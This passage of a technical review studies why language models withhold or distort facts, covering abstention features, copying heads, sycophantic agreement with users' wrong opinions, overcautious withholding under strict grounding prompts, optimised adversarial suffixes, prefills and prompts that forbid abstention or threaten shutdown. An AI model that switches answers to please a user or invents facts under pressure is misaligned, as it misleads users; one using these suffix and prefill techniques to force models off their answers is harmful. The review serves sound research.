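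An experiment using a question about Josh Batson, one of the paper's own researchers, suggests how to test whether a model is withholding an answer it can recall. The model abstained when asked to name a paper he had written, but it invented one when the researchers activated its "known answer" features. If the model could recall a real title, activating those features should have produced it at least occasionally, unless the intervention itself disrupted recall. Repeating the experiment on facts that the model states under another wording would show how often its default of abstaining blocks a correct answer.

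The circuit is probably only part of the explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model abstain about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The tracing method also gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

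### Features that separate known from unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked each base model to complete facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. For each feature they then calculated

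$$s = (\text{share of known names that activate it}) - (\text{share of unknown names that activate it})$$

and the reverse for features that detect unknown names. They selected the features that worked best on their worst type of name, so that a feature for famous athletes, for example, would not qualify.

The selected features can distinguish very similar names. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activate the unknown-name feature. A misspelled name in a question might therefore lead a model to withhold a fact it could otherwise recall. Testing this would require comparing the model's replies, because the examples show only how the features respond.

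The researchers found the features in base models, but the same features affected abstention in the tuned versions. They gave Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised abstention to almost 100%, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced it. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent facts. The model normally abstained when asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player. With the known-name feature strengthened, it described him as a baseball player and gave a date.

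Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model reply that it couldn't provide LeBron James's birthplace, even though it could otherwise state that he was born in Akron, Ohio.

These results suggest that instruction tuning connects abstention to a signal already present after pretraining. That might explain why the model in Becker and colleagues' experiment learned to abstain often, but only when its training answers stayed within the base model's knowledge. If the training data includes confident answers about people unfamiliar to the model, the signal no longer predicts when to abstain.

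The interventions were very large, about twice the size of the hidden states they altered. Adding random features at the same strength served as a control, but the experiment shows only that the signal can control abstention, not how much it normally does.

The unknown-name feature may also affect recall. The later heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention even when the name was known. If an unusual spelling has the same effect, a model told to guess might invent an answer because it would have trouble looking up the fact. Correcting the spelling would then remove both the pressure to withhold and the difficulty with recall.

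A model can also abstain on a whole type of question. The tuned version of the first-generation Gemma 2B abstained on almost every question about basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues left players out of one analysis. The model probably withheld facts about famous players in some of those cases, but the researchers didn't check how many.

They identified abstentions by searching for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". This phrase describes a technical limitation rather than uncertainty about a birth date. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) uses a grader with separate labels for uncertainty, claimed inability, refusal and replies that reject the question's premise. Such labels would show whether the unknown-name feature makes all of these replies more likely or mainly one of them.

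Refusals of dangerous requests seem to depend on features that respond to harm rather than to unfamiliar names, so evidence about these refusals may not apply when a model declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar name, or vice versa.

### Recalling a fact or copying a falsehood

A model can also give a false answer because the prompt contains it. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives. Strengthening two of them in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%.

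Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small correctly completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 test facts without the false statement, although the original paper had described all of them as known. They rebuilt the dataset and still reproduced the main results.

They then replaced "Redefine" with another word in some prompts, and in others replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows the share of GPT-2 small's answers that gave the fact rather than the stated falsehood, excluding all other replies.

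| Opening word | Text to complete | Unmodified model | Two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| Review | Repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Assess | Repeated sentence | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Redefine | Question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Turning the sentence into a question helped about as much as modifying the heads. The opening word made little difference to the unmodified model. The 94% figure overstates the benefit of combining the question with the modified heads, because over 1,300 of the 4,329 replies in that condition stated neither the fact nor the falsehood.

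In Pythia 6.9B, a larger base model, the question format reversed the result, giving the fact the higher logit on average. The format had the least effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that repeating a sentence almost word for word makes a model more likely to finish it the same way.

The questions don't cover exactly the same facts as the sentences, however. The researchers kept only the facts that the model also gave correctly when asked a question, and they added some new ones. Part of the improvement may come from using facts the model knows better.

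A second replication, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem. It used the same 10,000 facts with several sentence patterns. When the false statement and the text to complete were both plain sentences, GPT-2 gave the fact 412 times. When both used the pattern "Many people know [subject]. It...", it gave the fact only 10 times. When the false statement began with "Consider [subject]" and the text to complete was a plain sentence, the count rose to 2,186. So matching wording does seem to encourage copying, at least in GPT-2.

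### What the "recall" heads do

Ortu and colleagues called the heads that favour the fact "factual recall heads", although they thought the heads worked by suppressing the false answer. Campregher and colleagues tested whether this suppression is specific to falsehoods by putting a true statement in the prompt instead of a false one. If the heads suppressed only false answers, strengthening them should not have made the true answer less likely.

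When the prompt stated the true answer, multiplying the heads' attention to it by ten made GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B less accurate. Both repeated the answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia mostly output "the" or "also" instead. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, which favours the fact only when the text to be copied is false.

The test facts made the heads look more useful than they are. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the fact nor the falsehood. Suppressing a false answer doesn't help much if the model has no strong alternative.

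These heads resemble the main suppressing heads in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Both lower the logit of a word that appears in the prompt and that the model would otherwise output. This makes the true answer more likely when the word is "Google" in a false statement, but less likely when the prompt forbids the word "California". A head's effect on accuracy depends on the prompt, so strengthening a fixed set of heads is not a general way to make a model more truthful.

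A head's effect also depends on the subject matter. In Pythia, some heads promoted the fact for one category of answer and the false statement for another. Dotsinski and colleagues likewise found that strengthening the two GPT-2 heads made the fact the more likely answer mainly in categories such as cars and computers, where product names often include the manufacturer.

### A user's mistaken opinion

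The replications used base models, which are not trained in how to treat a user's claims. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a related conflict in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They chose multiple-choice science questions that each model answered correctly when given only the question, but got wrong when the user added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

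Researchers replaced the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, with its value from the prompt without the opinion. In Llama, this began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12 of 32. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. In this control, replacing the hidden state had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore seems to reach the last token before the model retrieves an answer, and to bias that retrieval.

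In Llama, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of the model's agreement with the user but barely changed its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carried the opinion.

Copying doesn't explain this result well. The researchers repeated the test with opinions that described an answer without using any of its words, such as calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same, and eight of ten also matched when the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions instead of choosing a letter.

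When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads matched. Several of the others carried information about the model's original, correct answer, and Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. Patching shows that the heads contribute to the change of answer, but a head can carry information about an answer without lowering its logit. Measuring each head's effect on that logit directly, as in *Forbidden Facts*, would test the explanation better.

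If this is right, stated opinions and repeated doubt call for different remedies. A stated opinion can steer the model toward the wrong answer before it has retrieved the right one, so removing the opinion from the prompt matters most. Repeated doubt suppresses an answer the model has already given, so its first reply may be a better guide to what it can recall than later ones.

### Newer models and longer answers

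Most of the models in these experiments are small or old compared with current assistants. Comparing models within each line of research gives some idea of which findings are likely to carry over to them.

| Mechanism | Models | What changed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a forbidden word | Llama 2 chat, 7B to 70B | 34–36 components sufficed at every size, but the "California" trick was not found at 70B |
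| Recognising names | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Similar features appeared in all, with weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama than in Gemma 2 2B |
| Copying against recall | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | A few heads were decisive in the first two but hard to find in Llama |
| Following a user's opinion | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | The stages were similar, but the number of heads involved varied |

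The findings about which heads matter carry over least well to other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, modifying the leading heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more heads for this function, or the method may fail to find the right ones. The absence of the "California" trick is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues had analysed the heads of the 70B model in much less detail.

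Anyone can test the broader patterns on a current model without access to its weights, which makes them more promising. If name recognition still controls abstention, a model should abstain more often when a question contains an invented name than when it contains a familiar one, even if it can't recall the fact in either case. Misspelling a familiar name should also increase abstention. These tests can confirm the behaviour, but they can't confirm which circuit produces it.

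The studies also focused on single-word answers, which limits what they show about longer replies. Wang and colleagues measured the probability of one token, as did both replication teams, and Lindsey and colleagues traced abstentions from the first token of the apology. In a longer reply, a model that can't output "California" might write "the Golden State", and one that begins with an apology might still name a sport.

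Models that reason before replying complicate this further, since they may write the fact in their reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. None of these experiments traced that process. Researchers could do so by patching hidden states both where the fact appears in the reasoning and where the visible reply begins. If the fact is present at the first point and suppressed at the second, the model has recalled it but withheld it.

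## Instructions added to a question

Anyone can add an instruction to a question. The instruction usually changes whether the model should answer, what form the answer should take, or which source it should use.

| What it changes | Wording from an experiment | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer | "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information" | After the question |
| Whether to answer | "Otherwise return exactly IDK" | System prompt |
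| Form of the answer | "Answer with one word only" | Between a passage and the question |
| Source of the answer | "using only the provided facts" | System prompt |

Only the first example is strictly a suffix. The one-word request comes before the question, and the other two are in the system prompt, where a developer's template can add them to every conversation without the user knowing.

An instruction's position may matter as well as its wording, because an instruction in the system prompt can affect how the model processes a name in the question, whereas one added after the question can't. A result for one position may therefore not hold for the other.

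Many instructions also have two effects. For example, "Just respond with DD-MM" specifies the format of a birthday but leaves no obvious room for "I don't know". Adding an "Unknown" option explicitly allows the model to abstain.

### Using only the supplied facts

Companies often connect a model to a database. Software looks up facts related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, along with a grounding instruction to use only those facts. The instruction discourages the model from making up facts, but it also forbids the model from using knowledge it gained in training.

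In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions about entries in Wikidata, a public database. In a strict system prompt, Canedo told the models to answer "using only the provided facts", but the space for the facts contained only a note that none were available. In a permissive prompt, the instruction was to answer to the best of their knowledge.

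The score, F1, measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Precision, $P$, is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply (a different sense of "recall" from remembering a fact). F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference answer is "Alexander von Humboldt" and the reply is "Alexander Humboldt", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. A reply with no words in common scores 0.

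| Prompt, with no facts supplied | F1 |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.299 |
| Strict | 0.035 |
| Strict, reworded | 0.019 |

The strict prompt cut the score to less than an eighth of its value under the permissive prompt. Since the questions and models were the same, many of the missing answers were facts the models knew but didn't state. The reworded version told the models to base their answers "exclusively on the facts provided below", so the effect doesn't depend on one particular sentence.

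F1 can't separate the two factors of accuracy, because an abstention and a completely wrong answer both score 0. The models probably abstained, since the strict prompt left them no permitted source for an answer, but confirming this would require a count of attempts.

A related test gives better evidence that the permissive answers came from the models' weights. Canedo gave the models facts from a different question. They scored 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under a permissive prompt that invited them to add their own knowledge. Under the permissive prompt, they scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without being given facts and 0.006 on questions they couldn't. If the permissive wording had mainly encouraged lucky guesses, the second figure should have been higher.

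Canedo limits the main result to evaluations with no facts in the prompt. A working system normally finds some facts to include, and then the instruction may do much less harm. The two prompts also differed in more than the grounding instruction. The strict prompt required a fixed format that listed supplied facts as evidence, which a model given no facts can't provide. The gap of 0.264 therefore measures the effect of changing the whole prompt.

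The format caused a worse problem when the prompt did contain the correct facts. Replies to the strict prompt began with "Answer:", as instructed, while replies to the permissive prompt were often free prose, which the scoring program had a backup method for reading. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with the backup switched on and to raise it by 0.039 with the backup switched off. Both results were statistically significant, even though they came from the same replies. Canedo concludes that the experiment can't measure how much grounding lowers F1 when the facts are correct. The backup made no difference to the test without facts, so that result doesn't have this flaw.

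An earlier version of the work also reported a finding that was later withdrawn. On questions that required four linked facts, supplying the facts seemed to lower F1 by 0.338, but this compared the strict prompt with the facts to the permissive prompt without them. With the strict prompt in both conditions, supplying the facts raised F1 by 0.147, although this result comes from 12 questions and isn't statistically significant. The apparent harm had come from the instruction. Anyone testing a suffix can make the same mistake by changing another part of the prompt at the same time.

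### Asking for one word

Asking for an answer in a particular form can also change its content. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) found this in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, which studies how to make models follow a document that contradicts what they know. One passage states that the BBC developed macOS, and the answer "BBC" counts as a success. A higher score therefore means that the model follows the passage more often and states fewer of the facts it knows.

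The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they kept only the passages whose false claim it did not repeat, which left 180 to 254 passages per model. Llama answered 92% of its remaining questions correctly without a passage. The flip rate is the share of replies that convey the passage's claim without denying it or giving the true answer instead. It starts at zero because of how the researchers chose the passages.

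They then inserted different texts between the passage and the question. Ten were ordinary instructions, from "Only use the context to answer" to a request to role-play. The table gives the flip rates for the least and most effective of these instructions, and for two strings of 20 tokens.

| Inserted text | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective instruction | 55.2% | 40.2% | 66.1% |
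| Most effective instruction | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
| Random tokens | 29.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised tokens | 100.0% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Results differed by 29 to 41 percentage points between instructions with nearly the same meaning, and the best wording varied by model. "Answer the question based on the context" ranked fifth of ten for Llama and last for Gemma. A developer who picks an instruction by testing it on one model has little reason to expect the same benefit with another.

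All ten instructions ended with "Answer with one word only". The researchers also ran them without this request and report that, for one instruction, including it raised the flip rate from 0.885 to 0.961 on Mistral and from 0.806 to 0.994 on Gemma. Without it, the models often stated the false claim and then withdrew it, which they could not do in one word. Gemma, for example, wrote that Yerevan is the capital of Munich, then added that this was incorrect in reality.

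The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Ho and colleagues say the request adds 4–12 points, but the increase for Gemma is almost 19. Both figures for Mistral are also well above the 68.9% they list for its most effective instruction. Still, the examples of models withdrawing a claim make the direction of the effect believable.

Asking for a one-word answer to an ordinary factual question could remove useful information in the same way. A model that would otherwise write "Possibly Oasis, but I'm not certain" has to shorten this to "Oasis" or "Unknown". "Oasis" hides the model's uncertainty, while "Unknown" leaves out a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given with a warning. Which happens more often probably depends on the model, and the passages about macOS and Munich don't test it.

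Asking a model to answer only if it knows also doesn't help much. OpenAI's paper describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to give just the number if it knew. In ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the correct answer is 1. The requested format left no room to express doubt, though the model may have had none.

Longer replies are harder to score, however. The models often mention a claim in order to reject it, so a program that only searched for the false answer would have counted 71–98% of the replies as successes before any instruction was added, even though the true figure was zero. Ho and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5 read each reply in full. One of the researchers labelled 2,265 answers without seeing its verdicts, and where the two could be compared, they almost always agreed. Replies also need to be read in full when testing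 whether a suffix brings out a withheld fact, since a reply can contain the correct name and still deny that it is the answer.

### Suffixes found by a search program

The optimised tokens in the table are mostly gibberish rather than an ordinary instruction. A program found them by starting with the letter x repeated 20 times. At each of 100 steps, it calculated which replacement tokens were likely to make the passage's false answer more probable, tried 512 of the resulting strings and kept the best one. This search requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished text into a prompt. Ho and colleagues call the text a suffix because it comes at the end of the passage, although it comes before the question.

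The older dispute over optimised prompts raises the concern that the string itself might encode the answer. To check this, the researchers kept each string and changed the passage. When they blanked out the false answer, the models gave it only 12–15% of the time, and when they deleted the passage, no more than 5%. When they replaced the false answer with another one, the models gave the new answer 59–90% of the time. The string therefore works mainly by making the model follow the passage.

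They also used 20 passages to search for a single string per model, then tested it on other passages. The strings flipped 97% of Llama's answers, 86% of Mistral's and 91% of Gemma's. The best handwritten instruction did better on Llama and Gemma but much worse on Mistral, where it flipped 67%. Optimisation therefore isn't always worth the trouble when a model already responds well to plain language.

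The random tokens are also a useful control. On Llama, a meaningless string flipped 29% of the answers. If an instruction changes a similar share of a model's replies, the change may have nothing to do with what the instruction means. A test of "give your best guess" should therefore also include an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

The optimised string changes the reply it was optimised for but doesn't remove the true fact from the model. When the researchers repeated the question in the next turn without new evidence, Llama kept the false answer only 17% of the time, and it sometimes wrote that its first statement was incorrect. With a handwritten instruction, it kept the false answer 81% of the time.

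### Telling a model always to answer

Instructions that forbid abstention are the most likely to draw out a fact the model would otherwise withhold, but also the most likely to produce a made-up answer. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested such instructions on 11 models. The experiment was originally designed to study how models behave when someone threatens to shut them down, so it varied the system message and the suffix separately.

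| Condition | System message | Suffix | Added request to reason in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | None | None |
| D′ | None | None | Neutral |
| B | Threat | None | Detailed |
| C | Threat | None | Neutral |
| A | Threat | Yes | None |
| F | Harmless | Yes | None |

Comparing B with D′ shows the effect of the threat without the suffix, and comparing F with D shows the effect of the suffix without the threat. However, F differs from D in both the system message and the suffix, so the design would be stronger with one more condition that has a harmless system message and no suffix.

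In 133 of the 291 tasks, the model had to recognise whether a question was answerable. In 33, it had to notice an ambiguity and ask for clarification, and in the other 125, it had to judge a proposed solution. Each model gave 873 replies per condition, three for each task. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate run with its own baseline.

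| Model | Accuracy without suffix | Fall with suffix and harmless message | Fall with suffix and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3% | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 78.6% | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 9.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% | 8.2 | 17.8 |
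| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.9% | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The threat alone changed accuracy by less than 3 points in every model. By Kumar's count, the suffix lowered accuracy significantly in the same 8 of the 11 models with or without the threat. Adding the threat to the suffix lowered accuracy much further in DeepSeek V4 Pro but seems to have slightly reduced the suffix's effect on Gemini and GPT-5.4, and nobody has explained why.

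The wording of the suffixes suggests a simpler explanation than the cognitive collapse Kumar describes. The suffix for unanswerable questions prohibited claiming insufficient information, the one for ambiguous requests prohibited asking for clarification, and the one for proposed solutions stated that the solution was correct. These instructions ruled out the right response when it was to decline, ask or object. A model that followed them would lose points, as the models in Canedo's experiment did when they followed the strict prompt.

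The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. With both the suffix and the threat, the model mostly stopped declining unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 15.7%. Its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. The suffix produced no additional correct answers, but the tasks weren't chosen to include facts the model was withholding, so the experiment can't show how many such facts an instruction like this would recover.

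The count of 8 is somewhat generous. Gemma 3 27B's result has a p-value of 0.015, which is above the cut-off of 0.0045 that Kumar uses for the threat results to allow for 11 comparisons. The tests also treat the three replies to each task as independent, but they were strongly correlated, so the 873 replies contain roughly as much information as 300–415 independent ones. This hardly matters for Gemini's fall of 26.9 points, but it makes the smaller falls less certain. Comparing each task with itself across conditions would have used the data better.

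The interpretation of the Claude results also goes beyond the evidence. Kumar credits Anthropic's training method with making its models nearly immune, but the experiment compares finished models that differ in many ways, and only two of them are Anthropic's. Both also became worse at asking for clarification when given the suffix and the threat, with Sonnet losing 20 points on those tasks and Haiku 14.

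Kumar, an independent researcher, did all of this work alone and also created the benchmark that supplied the tasks. Kumar has released the code and every reply, so others can check the scoring and rerun the analysis. But an outside team would need to write its own questions and suffixes to show that the pattern doesn't depend on these particular ones.

A follow-up by the same researcher asked eight models about things that don't exist, such as an invented country, and varied how strongly the system prompt pushed them to answer. With no instruction about answering, the models correctly declined 87.6% of the time. The rate was similar, at 90.7%, when the prompt encouraged them to try even if uncertain. It fell to 64.7% when the prompt forbade them to say "I don't know" and to 53.7% when it ordered them never to refuse. Adding a threat of shutdown had almost no further effect. If this holds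 up, encouraging a model to guess is much safer than forbidding it to admit ignorance, although both tell it to answer.

The follow-up also tested whether pressure builds over a conversation. Some models, told never to refuse, correctly answered three real questions before receiving the one about an invented place. They declined 54.3% of the time, compared with 53.7% without the earlier questions. This is evidence against a large effect, but with about 637 replies per condition, the margin of error on the difference is around 5.5 points either way. The test also doesn't show what happens when a user repeatedly rejects "I don't know", because the models had answered the earlier questions successfully.

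The follow-up is preliminary in other ways too. An AI agent ran the experiment using Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that did best in it, though the plan was fixed and the scoring program didn't use a language model. The program's scores agreed only moderately with those of a language model that judged the same replies.

### Recovered facts and new errors

An instruction to answer can increase wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right. With the suffix "If you are not certain, give your best guess", it attempts 95 and gets 57 right, so its wrong answers rise from 12 to 38.

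| | Without suffix | With suffix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| Correct answers | 48 | 57 | +9 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 38 | +26 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 5 | −35 |
| Accuracy among attempts | 80% | 60% | −20 points |

If the suffix leaves the original 60 attempts unchanged, 9 of the 35 new attempts are correct (26%) and 26 are wrong, or almost three new errors for each correct answer gained.

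The 9 correct answers may not all be recovered facts. If each new question had ten equally plausible answers, random guessing would get three or four right. The 9 could also be a net figure if, for example, the suffix produced 12 new correct answers but made the model miss 3 questions it previously got right. Detecting this would require comparing the replies question by question, because the totals show only the net change.

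Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$, the suffix changes the total by

$$9 - 26c$$

This is positive only if $c$ is below about 0.35. A person who plans to look up every suggestion may be happy with these terms, since a wrong band name wastes only a few seconds. For someone asking about the dose of a medicine, the harm from a wrong answer far outweighs the benefit of a correct one.

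### Stating how sure the model must be

A prompt can specify how confident the model must be before it answers. OpenAI's paper proposes instructing models, in evaluation questions, to answer only if their chance of being right is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

With this penalty, the threshold and the scoring agree exactly. The earlier formula for when guessing is worthwhile reduces to $p > t$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right, and the expected score from answering is

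$$\frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

Take a model that has a 60% chance of being right:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

It should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the last two. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain by answering, even though the instruction tells it to abstain.)

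A threshold of 0 corresponds to ordinary exam scoring, which OpenAI suggests describing with the words "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". Most evaluations already score models this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing.

An instruction to answer only above a confidence threshold can work better than a request to guess if the model's confidence is higher for guesses that are more likely to be right. Suppose the 35 new attempts in the earlier example consist of 10 questions on which the model has a 70% chance of being right and 25 on which it has an 8% chance. Answering all of them yields, on average, 9 correct answers and 26 errors. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer only the first 10, which yields an average of 7 correct answers and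 3 errors.

But a model that can't distinguish the two groups gains nothing from the rule. OpenAI's paper proposes the rule but doesn't test whether models follow it. Other researchers have found that models' responses depend on the wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a threshold instruction written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of multiple-choice questions until the threshold reached 80%. Above that, it abstained on only 34.4%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction and chose one for their main experiment with Gemma. The chosen version required the model to output "5" when its confidence was too low, to request help from another model.

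To test whether a model follows the threshold, researchers need to vary it and check the answers at each level. If the model follows it, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should remove mainly the answers that had a 50–75% chance of being right. If answers disappeared at random, the accuracy of the remaining ones would not change. The abstention rate alone isn't proof either way, since a model may rarely abstain because it is confident about almost everything, or abstain often because the mere mention of abstaining made it more cautious.

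Such a rule can give the model little guidance. The prompt in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* states the threshold in the system message and adds two examples, in which the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and "IDK" when asked which whole number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday. Both replies would be right at almost any threshold, so the examples teach the format without explaining what the threshold means.

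Another useful test is to word the same rule in different ways. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses several wordings, including an instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, and a points system in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. Both set the same threshold. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error, which are the scores in OpenAI's formula. A model that applies the rule should abstain on the same questions under both wordings. If it doesn't, it is responding at least partly to the phrasing.

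## Opening words, related facts and examples that prime an answer

An instruction such as "give your best guess" leaves the model to write its own opening words. Priming the answer with a prefill, worked examples or related facts influences the reply more directly.

### Fixing the first words of a reply

Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the opening words of the reply and $y$ the rest. By the chain rule of probability,

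$$P(c, y \mid x) = P(c \mid x) \, P(y \mid x, c)$$

A prefill sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The model then samples only from continuations of the prefilled opening.

Suppose that a model, asked about the Boardwalk club, opens with an abstention 90% of the time and with "The band was" 10% of the time. After "The band was", it names the right band in 70% of replies. If the abstaining replies never go on to give the answer, the overall chance of a correct reply is

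$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.07$$

Prefilling the response with "The band was" raises the chance of a correct answer from 7% to 70%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong answer from 3% to 30%. Accuracy among attempts stays at 70% because the prefill changes only how often the model attempts an answer.

### When the model would rarely write the opening

That calculation is exact for a single question, but it can badly overstate the benefit across a set of questions. A model tends to open with an answer on the questions it knows best, so its accuracy on those replies is a poor guide to what happens when a prefill forces the same opening everywhere. Take 100 questions of two kinds:

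| Questions | Number | Opens with an answer | Correct after that opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Obscure | 80 | 2.5% | 30% |

Without the prefill, the model attempts 8 familiar questions and 2 obscure ones on average and gets 7 of the 10 right, the same 10% attempt rate and 70% accuracy as before. With the prefill, it gets 16 familiar questions and 24 obscure ones right, so its accuracy is 40% rather than 70%, and it gives 60 wrong answers instead of 3. The less often the model starts its answer to a question with a given opening, the less its ordinary replies reveal about what would follow that opening, so experimenters need to measure accuracy after the prefill directly.

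An opening that the model is unlikely to write itself can still improve its answers, though it might also lead the model into strange text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested many openings on Olmo 3 7B, a base model, using 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 42.2% with no prefill and 77.9% when its reply began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". A shorter version of this opening ranked 542nd among the tokens the model might have written first, yet it still scored 74.9%. Ten openings that included randomly chosen tokens averaged about 39%.

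The effect of an opening seems to depend on what followed it in the training data. "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training. The researchers repeated a shortened version of that stage after replacing every "okay" in the data with "chicken". Prefilling "Chicken" had given 2.4% accuracy before the change. In the retrained model, it gave 37.2%, almost the same as "Okay". This is strong evidence that an opening can work through learned association, whatever the words mean.

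### Why tuning makes the opening so important

Instruction tuning changes the first words of a reply more than the later ones. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, collected tuned models' replies to 1,000 requests and compared each token with the corresponding base model's predictions. For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The two models differed most at the start of a reply, and the gap shrank as the reply went on. From about the fifth token, the average rank of the tuned model's choice in the base model's predictions was better than fifth.

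Tuning most changed tokens such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the base model, given the preceding words, already favoured "Chihuahua", the key fact. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches style and that knowledge comes from pretraining.

Calling these tokens "style" understates their effect, though. If tuning makes "sorry" the most probable first word, it can keep the model from stating a fact even when it leaves every later prediction unchanged. The method also gives the base model all of the tuned model's earlier words, so the late agreement shows what the base model would write after that opening, not that it would have reached the same point on its own. This is the useful comparison for explaining prefills, because a prefill also supplies the opening words.

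The training formula given earlier may explain why the change is concentrated at the start of the reply. Suppose the target reply is "Sorry, I don't know", and the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02. The slope for that word's logit is −0.98, so training raises the logit strongly. After "Sorry, I don't", the model may already give "know" a probability of 0.9, and the slope is only −0.1. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument for refusals, because a consistent model will finish a refusal it has begun and so has little left to learn from the later words.

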